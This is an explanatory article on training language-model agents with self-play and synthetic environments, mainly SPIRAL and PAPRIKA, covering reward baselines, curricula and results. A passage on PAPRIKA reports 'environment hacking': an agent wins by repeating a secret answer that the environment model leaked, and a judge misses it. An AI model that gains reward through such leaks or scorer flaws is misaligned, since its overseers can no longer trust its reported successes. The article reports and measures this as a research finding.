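# Self-play and synthetic environments for training language-model agents

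## What does it mean to train an agent without human-written examples?

A language-model agent is a language model that works on a task over several turns, writing an action, reading the reply, and using it to choose the next action. Developers have usually trained such agents on material that people prepared, such as worked solutions, questions with an answer key, or practice software. With self-play and synthetic environments, models produce that material instead. In self-play, a model trains against a copy of itself, or on tasks that a copy of itself writes. A synthetic environment is a simulated setting, often written or run by a language model, in which the agent can practise cheaply. In 2025, SPIRAL had a model play games against itself, and PAPRIKA trained one on simulated information-gathering tasks. By 2026, researchers had models writing entire practice environments as code.

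### One game, from first question to score

*Training a Generally Curious Agent* (Tajwar, Jiang et al., 2025), the paper that introduced PAPRIKA, includes the record of a game of twenty questions. The agent, a small open model called Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that has been trained with PAPRIKA, has to identify a secret animal. It learns from its first three questions that the animal is a mammal, doesn't live mainly on land, and lives in saltwater. After learning that the animal is a carnivore with fins, it asks whether it is a shark, though the first answer had already ruled that out. It then learns from two more questions that the animal has a dorsal fin and isn't small. On its ninth question, it guesses an orca and gets the reply "Goal reached", which ends the game.

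The environment is everything on the other side of that conversation. Here it is a second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, which is given the secret word and instructed to reply only "Yes", "No" or "Goal reached". Each secret word makes a separate task. One complete game is an episode, and its written record is a trajectory. The episode ends when the agent names the animal or runs out of questions, and the environment gives a score, called the reward, only at that point. No earlier signal marks the shark question as a bad one, so the training method has to infer from the final score which of the nine questions deserved credit.

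Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can win one game and lose the next with the same secret. The share of attempts that succeed is the success rate, written p. (Before the PAPRIKA training, this model failed to find the orca in all four of its attempts. In one of them it established that the animal lived in water and later asked whether it was a human.)

An environment can also be an ordinary program. GPT-4o-mini could not give accurate letter-by-letter feedback in the word game Wordle, so Tajwar and colleagues wrote fixed rules for it. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard form for such programs. The `reset` function starts an episode and returns the first observation. The `step` function takes the agent's action and returns the next observation, the reward, and whether the episode is over. The paper's Wordle example takes about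 twenty lines of Python.

### What people normally supply

"Human-written examples" can refer to several things, and a system can do without one of them while relying heavily on the others. Demonstrations are records of someone doing the task well, which the model learns to imitate. Problems with answers require less human work, because the model finds its own solution and a checker looks only at the result. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, used both. The model first learned to imitate worked solutions to 776,000 problems, then trained on about 144,000 questions with reinforcement learning.

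Preference labels are people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. Developers typically use them to train a reward model, a second network that predicts such judgements. Agents also need environments, such as a mock airline website or a customer database, which someone has to build. Building them has become expensive. Liu and colleagues cite reports that major laboratories are considering spending more than $1 billion a year on environments. Finally, someone has to write the reward rules, which define success.

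A paper that claims to do without human data could mean any of these. In the twenty-questions game, nobody wrote a demonstration. GPT-4o-mini produced the secret topics and the instructions, and the agent trained on its own games. But people decided that twenty questions was worth practising and that a good game is a short, successful one. They also had to correct the scoring, because the environment model sometimes replied "Goal reached" to a wrong guess. Tajwar and colleagues added another call to GPT-4o-mini to judge the games and filter those out.

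### Learning from a score

Reinforcement learning requires only a number that rates what the learner did, whereas imitation requires the correct output for every input. When a rule or program computes that number, for example by checking whether an answer matches, tests pass, or a player has won a game, researchers call it a verifiable reward and the training "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", or RLVR. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and concluded that self-training works where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and degrades where they are not.

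A raw score is not yet a reason to change anything. Winning a game that the agent nearly always wins carries little news. Training therefore compares each episode with a reference level, the baseline, and the difference is the episode's advantage. The older standard method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the baseline, typically one about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which does without that network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average score serves as the baseline:

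advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Each token (word or word fragment) that the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. A positive advantage makes the token more probable in that context and a negative advantage makes it less probable, while a clipping rule limits the size of each update. *DeepSeekMath* took its rewards from a learned reward model. RLVR replaces that model's score with a 1 or 0.

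### Eight attempts at one task

Suppose the agent plays eight games with the same secret word and earns 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The formula then gives these advantages:

| Wins out of 8 | Group mean | Advantage of each win | Advantage of each loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

If the model wins four of the eight games, the update pushes it towards what it did in those four and away from what it did in the others. If it wins none or all eight, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the games produce no update, which wastes the computer time spent on them. (Many versions of GRPO also penalize drifting away from a reference model. That penalty still acts, but it carries no information about the task.) *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling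 and RL Training* (2026) describes the same waste from "zero-variance prompts" in training agents that call software tools.

Variance is the right word for it. A win comes with probability p and lies 1 − p above the mean, while a loss comes with probability 1 − p and lies p below it. The average squared distance from the mean is therefore

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)[(1 − p) + p] = p(1 − p)

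This equals ¼ − (p − ½)², so it peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. At p = 0.05 it is 0.0475, less than a fifth of the maximum.

Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025), in *LILO*, call p(1 − p) the learnability of a question. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that the improvement from one small update has an upper bound proportional to learnability. The proof applies to methods that only subtract the baseline. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which flattens the curve. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) shows that the sum of the absolute values of a group's advantages is then proportional to the square root of p(1 − p). In the table, that sum is 8 for four wins and 5.3 for one win. Without the division, the sums would be 4 and 1.75. It is doubtful that the flattening helps, since Foster and colleagues point to several attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's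 R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, that worked much better without the division.

With or without the division, the agent can learn from a group of attempts only if the group contains both wins and losses. For eight attempts, the chance of that is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *ThinkPrior* (2026) calculates this as 99.2% at p = 0.5 and 33.7% at p = 0.05 or 0.95, and *DRIFT* (2026) reports that it never falls below 83.2% when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Learnable tasks, which the current agent sometimes solves and sometimes fails, can therefore have a wide range of success rates around one half, but the chance of a mixed group drops steeply as p approaches 0 or 1.

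A success rate of one half doesn't guarantee that there is anything to learn. In a blog post, the investment firm Amplify Partners relates a counterexample from OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, in which a model is asked which side a flipped coin landed on. The model will be right about half the time, so the variance is as high as it can be, but no amount of training will improve its guesses.

### Where the next task comes from

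As the agent improves, a task that it once won in four of eight attempts becomes one it wins in all eight, and that task then stops producing updates. The agent therefore needs a curriculum, a selection of tasks or opponents that changes as it learns. Researchers have found three sources of such a curriculum.

An improving opponent is the most convenient way to keep training at a useful difficulty, because nobody has to measure the difficulty. If a game favours neither seat, an agent playing an equal copy of itself will win about half of the games that aren't draws, even as both get stronger. The variance of the result, p(1 − p) for a win rate of p, is largest at one half. The drawback is that the agent practises only that game.

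To select questions from a fixed pool, LILO typically draws four times as many as it will use at each training step, has the model try each one eight times, and trains on those with the highest p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate on the question. Foster and colleagues tested this with a one-billion-parameter model and a variant of PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems. Final test accuracy rose only slightly, from 22.8% to 24.9%, but the model matched the ordinary run's best score in less than a third of the steps. The extra attempts offset some of this saving when groups are small. Foster and colleagues also found that learnable questions became harder to find as training went on. A fixed pool can therefore run out of useful questions, whether people or a language model wrote it.

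A proposer, which can be a separate model or one role of a single model, keeps writing new tasks while a solver attempts them. In SPADE, one model plays both roles. The supply of tasks has no fixed end, but the proposer needs its own reward. The obvious choices are bad because rewarding it when the solver fails teaches it to write impossible tasks, while rewarding it when the solver succeeds teaches it to write trivial ones.

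### From backgammon to mazes

Learning from an improving opponent is decades old. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that learned backgammon by choosing the moves for both sides, starting from random weights. It played so badly at first that games often ran to hundreds or thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, a network that saw only the raw board played about as well as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from recorded expert games. Later versions added features that Tesauro designed by hand, and the best of them lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which used no handmade features. It was given the rules, a score of −1,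 0 or +1 at the end of each game, and 5,000 specialised processors to generate games. It passed Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and the finished version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

*Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) later split one agent into a proposer and a solver. The proposer sets a task by doing it, such as walking through a maze and flipping a switch, and the solver must then repeat or undo what the proposer did. The solver loses reward for every step it takes. The proposer's reward is max(0, solver's time − proposer's time), up to a scaling factor, so its best strategy is to find the simplest task that the solver cannot yet do. This works only where the environment can return to its starting state. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised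 Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) removed that restriction with a method called PAIRED. Its proposer builds mazes for two solvers, one in training and one on the proposer's side. The proposer's reward, called regret, is its ally's score minus the score of the solver in training. It gets nothing for a maze with no way out, because both solvers fail. In an unfamiliar labyrinth designed by a person, solvers trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% when the proposer only tried to make the solver fail and 0% when the training mazes were random. On a harder maze, the success rates were 18%, 0% and 0%.

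### Why fixed rules made it easier

Part of the explanation, which Tesauro gave himself, is that a board game is easy to simulate and its rules determine which moves are legal, when play ends and who won. A program that follows the rules of chess will not report checkmate when a position is merely lost. The environment model for twenty questions made an error of that kind, even though twenty questions is among the most clearly defined language tasks. For a customer complaint or a research question, there may be no program that can check whether the agent has finished the job.

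Backgammon also rewarded a beginner from the first game, because even random play ends with a winner. Tesauro thought the dice helped too, by forcing the program into a variety of positions. Without dice, he warned, a program could settle into a narrow range of play and learn a terrible strategy that happened to work against itself. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go. A language model with random weights would be worse off than a random backgammon player, because it would produce gibberish and never guess the orca. Self-play for language models therefore begins with a network already trained on a vast amount of human text.

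Self-play also has a different aim for language models. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game and wanted it only to win that game. Hardly anyone needs a language model that is good at twenty questions, so training on the game is useful only if it improves the model at other things, and the game's score doesn't measure that improvement.

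## How does SPIRAL train a model by having it play games against itself?

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a single language model by having it play both sides of three small games. They hoped that competition would teach it reasoning habits that are useful elsewhere, and they report gains of up to about ten points on mathematics and science benchmarks. Their main model was Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model that had finished general training on text but had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

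### Three small games

The games come from TextArena, a collection of text games for language models. TicTacToe is played on a three-by-three board that both players can see. Kuhn Poker uses a three-card deck of a jack, a queen and a king. Each player holds one card, the third stays hidden, and the players check, bet, call or fold. In one hand from the paper, the model holds the jack, the worst card, and its opponent has bet. The model calculates that calling would certainly lose two chips, while folding would lose only the one it has already put in, so folding is better. A match can run over several hands, so a sensible fold may help to win it.

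In Simple Negotiation, two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold. Each good is worth a different amount to each player, so both can gain from a trade, but only one can win. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained models on a TextArena game of this kind. *Breaking the Impasse* reports that the player whose goods are worth more at the end wins, and that the game is a draw if the values are equal or the turns run out. A player therefore has to find trades that the other will accept but gain less from.

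### From a finished game to an update

At each turn, the game program sends the model a description of the position and a prompt that identifies which player it is. The model writes out its reasoning and then a move. The program uses only the move to update the game, then sends the new position to the same model with the other player's prompt. In poker and negotiation, it adds the earlier moves to the description, because the current position alone doesn't show what the opponent has done.

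Every turn earns 0 until the game ends. The winner then gets +1 and the loser −1, or both get 0 for a draw. The two rewards always add up to zero, which is why such games are called zero-sum.

SPIRAL turns these rewards into a change of the model's weights with REINFORCE, a method from 1992. For one game, the update follows the sum, over both players and all their turns, of

advantage of the player × ∇ log π(text of the turn | position, role, game)

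Here π is the probability that the model gives to the text it wrote, including both its reasoning and its move, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to make that text more probable. All of a player's turns in a game share one advantage. If the player with the jack folds correctly but loses the match anyway, the update discourages the fold along with any real mistakes. Only averaging over many matches can separate the correct fold from the mistakes. *MARSHAL* (2025), which describes a similar self-play system, scores individual turns instead. Switching to one score per game made its models significantly worse, especially the one trained on TicTacToe.

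A full run had 400 steps of 128 samples each (51,200 in total) and took about 25 hours on eight H100 processors. The samples are probably single turns rather than whole games, since Wang and colleagues, who copied these settings, call them "game transitions". SPIRAL has no data gate (a filter on what may enter training), so every finished game goes into the batch. The same weights play both roles, so any improvement in one role immediately gives the other a stronger opponent.

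### Correcting for who moves first

The player who moves first in TicTacToe has an advantage, and a win from that seat is therefore weaker evidence of good play than a win from the other. SPIRAL handles this with role-conditioned advantage estimation, or RAE, which keeps a separate baseline b for each role in each game. The baseline is a running average of the rewards R that the role has earned:

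b ← αb + (1 − α)R

advantage = R − b

Liu and colleagues set α to 0.95, so each new result has a weight of 5%, and they start all the baselines at zero.

Suppose that the baseline has reached +0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second. If there are no draws, this means that the first player has been winning 70% of the games. The advantages are then:

| Result | First player | Second player |
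|---|---|---|
| First player wins, as expected | 1 − 0.4 = +0.6 | −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 |
| Second player wins, an upset | −1 − 0.4 = −1.4 | 1 + 0.4 = +1.4 |

An upset therefore counts for more than twice as much as an expected result. Over many games, each role's advantages average out to zero: 0.7 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 1.4 = 0 for the first player. (SPIRAL's published algorithm updates the baseline just before subtracting it. This only multiplies every advantage by 0.95.)

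A single baseline shared by both roles cannot bring each role's average advantage to zero. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *GameSmith* that the average return over both roles in a zero-sum game is always zero. A shared running average would therefore stay close to zero and barely change the rewards, leaving an average advantage of +0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second. Setting the baseline to +0.4 by hand would correct the first player's average but lower the second player's to −0.8.

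The sources disagree about how a shared baseline harms training. *Stratagem* (2026) and Wang and colleagues write that it biases the update. Li and colleagues correctly give the standard result that a baseline independent of the player's own actions leaves the expected update unchanged and affects only its variance. The probabilities of everything the model could write in a given position add up to one, so encouraging all of it equally has no effect on average. But a small batch contains only a few of those possible outputs, and the update pushes the model towards whichever ones it happened to write.

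RAE removes more noise when the game is more lopsided. Without draws, the average squared advantage is 1 when the baseline is zero. With the right baseline for each role, it is 1 − b², or 0.84 in the example. If the first player won 90% of the time, b would be 0.8 and the average would fall to 0.36.

The right baseline also changes during training. Averaged over SPIRAL's three games, the first player won 42.7% of self-play games at the start and 62.4% at step 400, which corresponds to a baseline rising from about −0.15 to +0.25. The average game lasted 1.69 moves at the start and 9.55 at step 400. TicTacToe takes at least five moves to win, so many of the early games almost certainly ended because a player made an invalid move.

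### The run that stopped reasoning

To test RAE, Liu and colleagues ran the same training with plain REINFORCE on the raw rewards. The model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it produced little more than the word "bet" in the required format. Its score on general reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%. With RAE, the reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the general score rose from 40% to 47%.

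The paper places the start of this "thinking collapse" within 100 steps in one passage and after 200 in another, while the mathematics score drops at about step 150. A web overview of *SPIRAL*, written for the 2025 version, also gives 200 steps, but reports that the reasoning shrinks from 3,500 characters. Without RAE, the size of the updates followed a similar course, spiking erratically and then falling almost to zero after step 200, when the model had more or less stopped learning.

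Liu and colleagues think noisy updates drove the model into this state. That is plausible but a little surprising, because with the first player winning 62.4% of games, role baselines would reduce the average squared advantage by only about 6%. One of the three games may be much more lopsided than the average, and early training may have been worse than the figures from the start and end suggest. The experiment shows that RAE prevented the collapse, but it is weaker evidence for why.

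*MARSHAL* provides separate evidence that the roles matter. It tested removing a similar correction for each player, and performance fell for the models trained on TicTacToe and Kuhn Poker. The effect was mild for a model trained on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which both players earn similar returns. We would expect this pattern if the correction works by accounting for one role tending to earn more than the other.

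RAE works less well when there are many games. Li and colleagues had a language model write new games and expanded them into hundreds of variants, most of which came up only a few times in training. With SPIRAL's settings, a baseline that starts at zero moves only 23% of the way to its proper value after five results, and needs about 45 to get 90% of the way. On this collection, RAE raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on 13 reasoning benchmarks only from 62.5 to 62.7, while an estimator that uses information from similar games reached 64.9. With RAE, the score also tended to peak within 40 steps and then fall below its starting point. On SPIRAL's original three games, where each baseline gets many results, RAE raised the average from 60.6 to 62.5.

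### Opponents that never improve

Self-play is more complicated than training against a fixed opponent, so Liu and colleagues tested whether the added complexity was justified. They trained the model against a player that chose random moves and against two language models, Mistral-Small-3 and Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite.

Training collapsed when the model played against an opponent that made random moves. The overview of *SPIRAL* attributes this to the difficulty of learning the format. The model earns a reward only if all its moves in a game are valid, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially as the game gets longer. If each move were valid 80% of the time, only about a third of five-move sequences would be fully valid. But a model that hasn't learned the format faces the same difficulty against any opponent, so this can't be the whole explanation.

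When trained against Mistral or Gemini, the model improved at first and then levelled off. In runs on Kuhn Poker alone, self-play raised the model's average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 43.4%. Training against Mistral lowered the average to 29.6%, and training against Gemini lowered it slightly, to 33.4%.

Liu and colleagues also compare how the win rates developed:

| Training step | Trained against Gemini: wins against Gemini | Self-play: wins against its own copy from 16 steps earlier |
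|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0% | 52.3% |
| 128 | 37.5% | 51.7% |
| 384 | 62.5% | 50.9% |

The SPIRAL paper takes the fixed-opponent model's rise from a 0% to a 62.5% win rate against Gemini as a sign that the model was exploiting Gemini's weaknesses instead of continuing to learn. The win rate alone doesn't show this. At a win rate p of 62.5%, p(1 − p) is 0.234, close to its maximum of 0.25, so the games still had varied results to learn from. The self-play model's win rate against a related model, Gemini-2.0-Flash, also rose, from 12.5% to 67.4%, and the paper counts that rise as progress. The benchmark scores are much better evidence that the model learned less from the fixed opponent than from self-play.

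### What a win rate near 50% means

Liu and colleagues read the other column, which stays between 50.9% and 52.3%, as confirmation that self-play keeps adapting the challenge to the model. The figures do show that the opponent was well matched, but they would also be close to 50% if the model had stopped learning, because it would be playing an identical copy of itself.

The small margin above 50% could still matter. If the model always beat its copy from 16 steps earlier 52% of the time, and these gains added up in the way that chess ratings assume, it would beat the original model in about 87% of games after 384 steps. With a win rate of 50.9% against the earlier copy, that figure would be about 70%. However, it takes roughly 12,000 games to distinguish 50.9% from 50% with reasonable confidence, and even a real gain might come from tricks that work only against the model's own style of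 play.

Two copies can also have an even overall record when the model has nothing left to learn from a game. If the first player always wins, two equal copies that take turns going first will each win half of the games, but the result for each role will never change. RAE's baselines will settle at +1 and −1, and every advantage will then be zero. Perfect play in TicTacToe has a similar effect because every game is a draw. In Kuhn Poker, the cards would still produce winners and losers even if both copies played perfectly, so the advantages would be large but would reflect the luck of the deal.

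Wang and colleagues found that self-play can stall this way in practice. They trained models on three games played mostly through free conversation: a resource negotiation, a bargaining game over a fixed sum of money, and Don't Say It, in which each player tries to trick the other into saying a secret word. They tracked how much the results varied using a measure they call match entropy, which is zero when every game ends the same way and highest when wins, draws and losses are equally common. In SPIRAL-style training, match entropy fell quickly and stayed near zero, and the advantages and updates shrank with it.

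The problem didn't show up in the usual training records. In the negotiation game, average reward and game length looked normal while the model's win rate against a fixed Gemini opponent fell. Wang and colleagues then changed the baseline so that, when results become uniform, the most common result earns less credit and rare ones earn more. Their 4-billion-parameter model won 32.4% of its negotiation games against three commercial models, compared with 16.8% for their rerun of SPIRAL. In the word game, the win rates were 56.7% and 45.9%.

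These conversational games leave far more room than TicTacToe for two copies to settle into a routine, so SPIRAL's own runs may have gone better. Its win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash kept rising for most of the run. But Liu and colleagues also say that gains began to level off during long training, and a self-play win rate that stays near 50% does not show this.

### Playing unfamiliar games

Games against outside opponents are a better test of what the model learned. Liu and colleagues tested it against Gemini-2.0-Flash on the three training games and three it had never played. In Snake, players steer around a grid collecting apples. In Pig Dice, they roll for points but lose the turn's points if they roll a 1. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other. They also tested specialists, each trained on only one game, and the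 ordinary instruct version of the model, which had conventional assistant training instead of SPIRAL.

| Model | Average win rate, training games | Average win rate, unseen games | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, before SPIRAL | 18.2% | 19.2% | 18.7% |
| TicTacToe specialist | 37.2% | 68.5% | 52.9% |
| Kuhn Poker specialist | 36.1% | 69.4% | 52.7% |
| Negotiation specialist | 27.9% | 69.3% | 48.6% |
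| Trained on all three games | 47.1% | 71.8% | 59.5% |
| Ordinary instruct model | 49.1% | 66.1% | 57.6% |

In the paper's main comparison, the model trained on all three games scores 59.5% and the best specialist scores 52.9%. Much of that lead comes from the training games, where each specialist had practised only one. On unseen games alone, the lead over the best specialist is 2.4 points.

Part of the large improvement over the base model probably came from just learning to make legal moves, since the base model did worse than random play at both TicTacToe and Kuhn Poker. The instruct model, a harder comparison, did slightly better than the SPIRAL model on the training games, mainly because it won 46.2% of its negotiations to SPIRAL's 33.2%, but it did worse on the unseen games.

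The Pig Dice results call for some caution. Every trained model beat Gemini in at least 97.6% of these games, which is hard to credit to skill in a dice game. The negotiation specialist won 98.6% against Gemini but only 1.1% against the other two specialists, so Gemini must have been playing very badly or making invalid moves. Without Pig Dice, the multi-game model still leads the instruct model by about seven points and the best specialist by about three on Snake and Truth and Deception together.

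Liu and colleagues also compared the SPIRAL model with one trained to imitate 25,000 winning games played by the much larger Qwen3-32B, using both the original training games and larger versions of them. On the original games, the SPIRAL model won 47.1% on average and the imitation-trained model won 39.1%. On the larger versions, their win rates fell to 36.1% and 18.4%. Nearly all of the SPIRAL model's drop came from TicTacToe, where its win rate halved on a five-by-five board. Its win rate fell by less than four points in either Kuhn Poker with five cards or the trading game with eight resources.

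## How does PAPRIKA teach a model to gather information from synthetic tasks?

PAPRIKA trains an agent to uncover something hidden in its environment, such as a secret word or the cause of a customer's problem. Unlike the other player in SPIRAL, who keeps the task difficult, this environment doesn't learn or compete with the agent. Training consists of playing a very large number of these games, sorting the better ones from the worse ones, and making the model play more like the better ones. Tajwar and colleagues hoped this would improve the model's information gathering in general, so that it could work out an unfamiliar task from the replies it gets, without further training.

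### Ten groups of tasks

PAPRIKA uses text-only tasks that take several turns, hide information the agent needs, and call for different strategies. The last column of the table gives the share of training tasks that the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, solved at least once in many attempts.

| Task group | What the agent must do | Environment | Turn limit | Training tasks | Solved at least once |
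|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | Name a secret topic | GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 1,499 | 84.0% |
| Guess my city | Name a secret city | GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 500 | 95.8% |
| Customer service | Find the cause of a fault | GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 628 | 96.0% |
| Murder mystery | Name the culprit | GPT-4o-mini | 20 | 203 | 95.1% |
| Wordle | Find a five-letter word | Program | 6 | 1,515 | 45.3% |
| Mastermind | Find a four-digit code | Program | 12 | 1,000 | 38.9% |
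| Cellular automata | Infer a rule from examples | Program | 6 | 1,000 | 73.7% |
| Battleship | Sink three hidden ships | Program | 20 | 1,000 | 39.8% |
| Minesweeper | Uncover every safe cell | Program | 20 | 1,000 | 46.6% |
| Bandit | Find the best-paying button | Program | 21 | 81 | 100.0% |

Four groups of tasks depend on general knowledge, so GPT-4o-mini plays the other role. In one customer service task, it receives both the complaint (a refrigerator that beeps and won't cool) and the cause (the door is slightly open), with instructions to answer like a customer with little technical knowledge. In murder mystery, it receives the whole story, including the culprit, and has the characters mislead the detective.

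The other six groups have exact rules, which a program applies more reliably. In cellular automata, the agent sees rows of zeros and ones before and after a hidden rule has changed them. It proposes a rule, sees what that rule would have produced, and tries again. In the test version of the bandit task, the agent can make 20 presses across five buttons and must then name the one that gives a reward most often. The best button gives a reward 60–70% of the time, and each of the others does so at most 40% of the time.

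GPT-4o-mini also generated the cities, complaints and crimes, while programs chose the codes, boards and payoffs at random. The environments still took a lot of human effort to implement, which Tajwar and colleagues list as a limitation of the method. They suggest training a model to generate suitable tasks instead.

### A quarter of a million attempts

The starting model attempts each training task 20 times. The attempts need to differ, because identical attempts would leave nothing to compare. Tajwar and colleagues therefore raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, which makes the model more likely to choose improbable tokens, and used a rule called min-p to keep the text coherent. With their setting of 0.3, the model can choose only tokens at least 30% as probable as the most probable one. If the top token has a probability of 0.5, the rule excludes every token with a probability below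 0.15.

Mastermind got 100 attempts per code because the model won so rarely. Over all ten groups, that makes roughly 250,000 attempts at 8,426 tasks.

PAPRIKA builds two training sets from these attempts. The first contains 17,181 successful games for the model to imitate, with at most one game of each length per task. The second contains 5,260 pairs of games, one pair per task. The better game in each pair is the success that took the fewest turns, and the worse one is a random pick from the games that failed or took many more turns. Always picking the worst game would have made the data less varied and the final model weaker.

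Because the ranking also depends on length, even a task the agent always wins can yield a useful pair, such as a win in six turns and a win in fifteen.

PAPRIKA drops tasks that the model never solves, which removed more than a third of them. Mastermind shows how much this method depends on the starting model. Its 38.9% chance of at least one win in 100 attempts would mean about one win in every 200 attempts if all its codes were equally hard. At that rate, the usual 20 attempts would have produced a win for only about 9% of the codes. Tajwar and colleagues acknowledge that PAPRIKA would work less well without a good base model.

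The paper's figure of about 22,500 training trajectories is the number of games in the first set plus the number of pairs in the second. It excludes the more than 200,000 attempts that the selection discarded, even though generating attempts took more compute than updating the model. The selection also left an uneven mixture of tasks, with twenty questions and guess my city supplying just over half of the games for imitation.

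The Minesweeper pairs also have a small flaw. The program places the mines only after the agent's first move, so two games of the same task can have different boards, and the better game may just have had the easier board. Tajwar and colleagues point this out and saw no significant effect on the model.

### Imitation, then comparison

Training starts with supervised fine-tuning on the successful games. The model then trains on the pairs with a multi-turn version of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. For each game, it calculates how much more probable the agent's turns have become since training began:

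shift = sum over the agent's turns of log [π(turn) ÷ π_ref(turn)]

Here π is, as before, the model's probability for the text of the turn, and π_ref is a frozen earlier copy's. Training then maximizes

log σ(β × [shift of the better game − shift of the worse game])

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant that controls how strongly the model reacts to differences. There is no advantage to calculate. The worse game does the job that the baseline does in GRPO, by giving the better one something to be better than.

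In both stages, only the agent's own tokens count toward the loss. The replies from GPT-4o-mini or the program stay in the context, so the model reads them but isn't trained to predict them. Otherwise, training would partly teach it to write "Yes" and "No" like the environment.

DPO can make both games less probable, because its objective depends only on the difference between their shifts. If the better game's shift falls by 1 and the worse game's by 5, the difference grows by 4 and the objective improves, even though the model has become less likely to play the better game. Tajwar and colleagues counter this by adding the imitation objective with equal weight. They also use only one pair per task, because they found that using several made the problem worse.

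PAPRIKA trains the model on data it generates itself, but not through self-play. Training is also offline, meaning that the model generates the games first and then trains on the stored set, whereas SPIRAL's model plays new games after every update. This is cheaper and lets generation and training run on different machines. A full set of experiments needed one machine with eight mid-range processors for training and at most about $1,000 of calls to OpenAI's models.

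### When the environment gives away the answer

In one game of guess my city, the agent guessed Santiago de Cuba. GPT-4o-mini replied that this was wrong and that the city was Camaguey, although it had been instructed in capital letters never to reveal the name. The agent's next message praised Camaguey at length, and the judge accepted this message, which contained the right name.

Tajwar and colleagues call this environment hacking, although the agent only made a guess and asked whether it was right. If the game enters the training set, the update makes whatever the agent wrote before and after the leak more probable, regardless of the agent's intent.

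PAPRIKA used two filters against such errors. The first discarded a game of twenty questions if GPT-4o-mini failed five times in a row to give one of its three permitted replies. The second was a judge, a separate call to GPT-4o-mini, which checked the agent's messages in all four conversational groups. Murder mystery depended entirely on the judge, because its environment replied "Goal reached" to any final accusation, right or wrong.

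The judge's prompts contain the correct answer and the agent's latest message, but not the environment's earlier replies. In the Camaguey game, the judge therefore could not detect that the agent had just read the name.

A manual check of 200 randomly chosen successes found three cases of hacking, or 1.5%, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 4.3%. The rate could also be higher in the preference pairs, because the better game in each pair is the shortest success out of 20, and an early leak makes a game very short. The larger GPT-4o made such mistakes much less often than GPT-4o-mini, but Tajwar and colleagues couldn't afford it. Since GPT-4o-mini also ran the tests, they advise readers to allow for these errors in the success rates.

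### What improved

After training on all ten groups, the model's average success rate on new tasks from the same groups rose by 47% relative to its original value, so a model that had won 40% of its games would now win about 59%. The trained model also needed fewer turns on average. In the four groups where Tajwar and colleagues tested the stages separately, the comparison stage improved on the results of imitation alone.

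Better formatting may account for part of this gain. In the six groups with program environments, a single answer in the wrong format loses the game. An agent that formats 97% of its turns correctly would get through all 21 turns of the bandit task only about 53% of the time. But formatting can't explain the gain in twenty questions, where the agent asks questions in plain English.

To test whether the starting model had just been trained on too few long conversations, Tajwar and colleagues fine-tuned it on 100,000 conversations between GPT-4 and its users from the WildChat collection. The fine-tuned model did worse than the starting model on all the task groups. This rules out the idea that any multi-turn text is enough, but it isn't a very good control, because the researchers suspect that the WildChat training caused the model to collapse. A model trained on ordinary conversations that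 hadn't collapsed would have been a more informative comparison.

Leave-one-out tests are better evidence for a general skill. In each, the model trains on nine task groups and then attempts the tenth. On the bandit task, its success rate rose from 42.25% to 62.25% without any bandit training. Random guessing would give 20%. The test used 100 sets of payoffs with four attempts at each, so the model gave about 80 more correct answers out of 400, far too many to be due to chance. Formatting may account for some of the gain, since the model could learn the same answer format from the other program games.

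The paper shows leave-one-out results for six representative groups. Performance improved on all six, but only minimally on Mastermind. Mastermind gives only the number of correct digits, so the agent has to reason across several guesses to find out which ones they are. The small gain is still a little surprising, because the model had trained on Wordle, which also gives feedback on how close a guess is, although it identifies the correct letters. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2% success rate for PAPRIKA on Mastermind.

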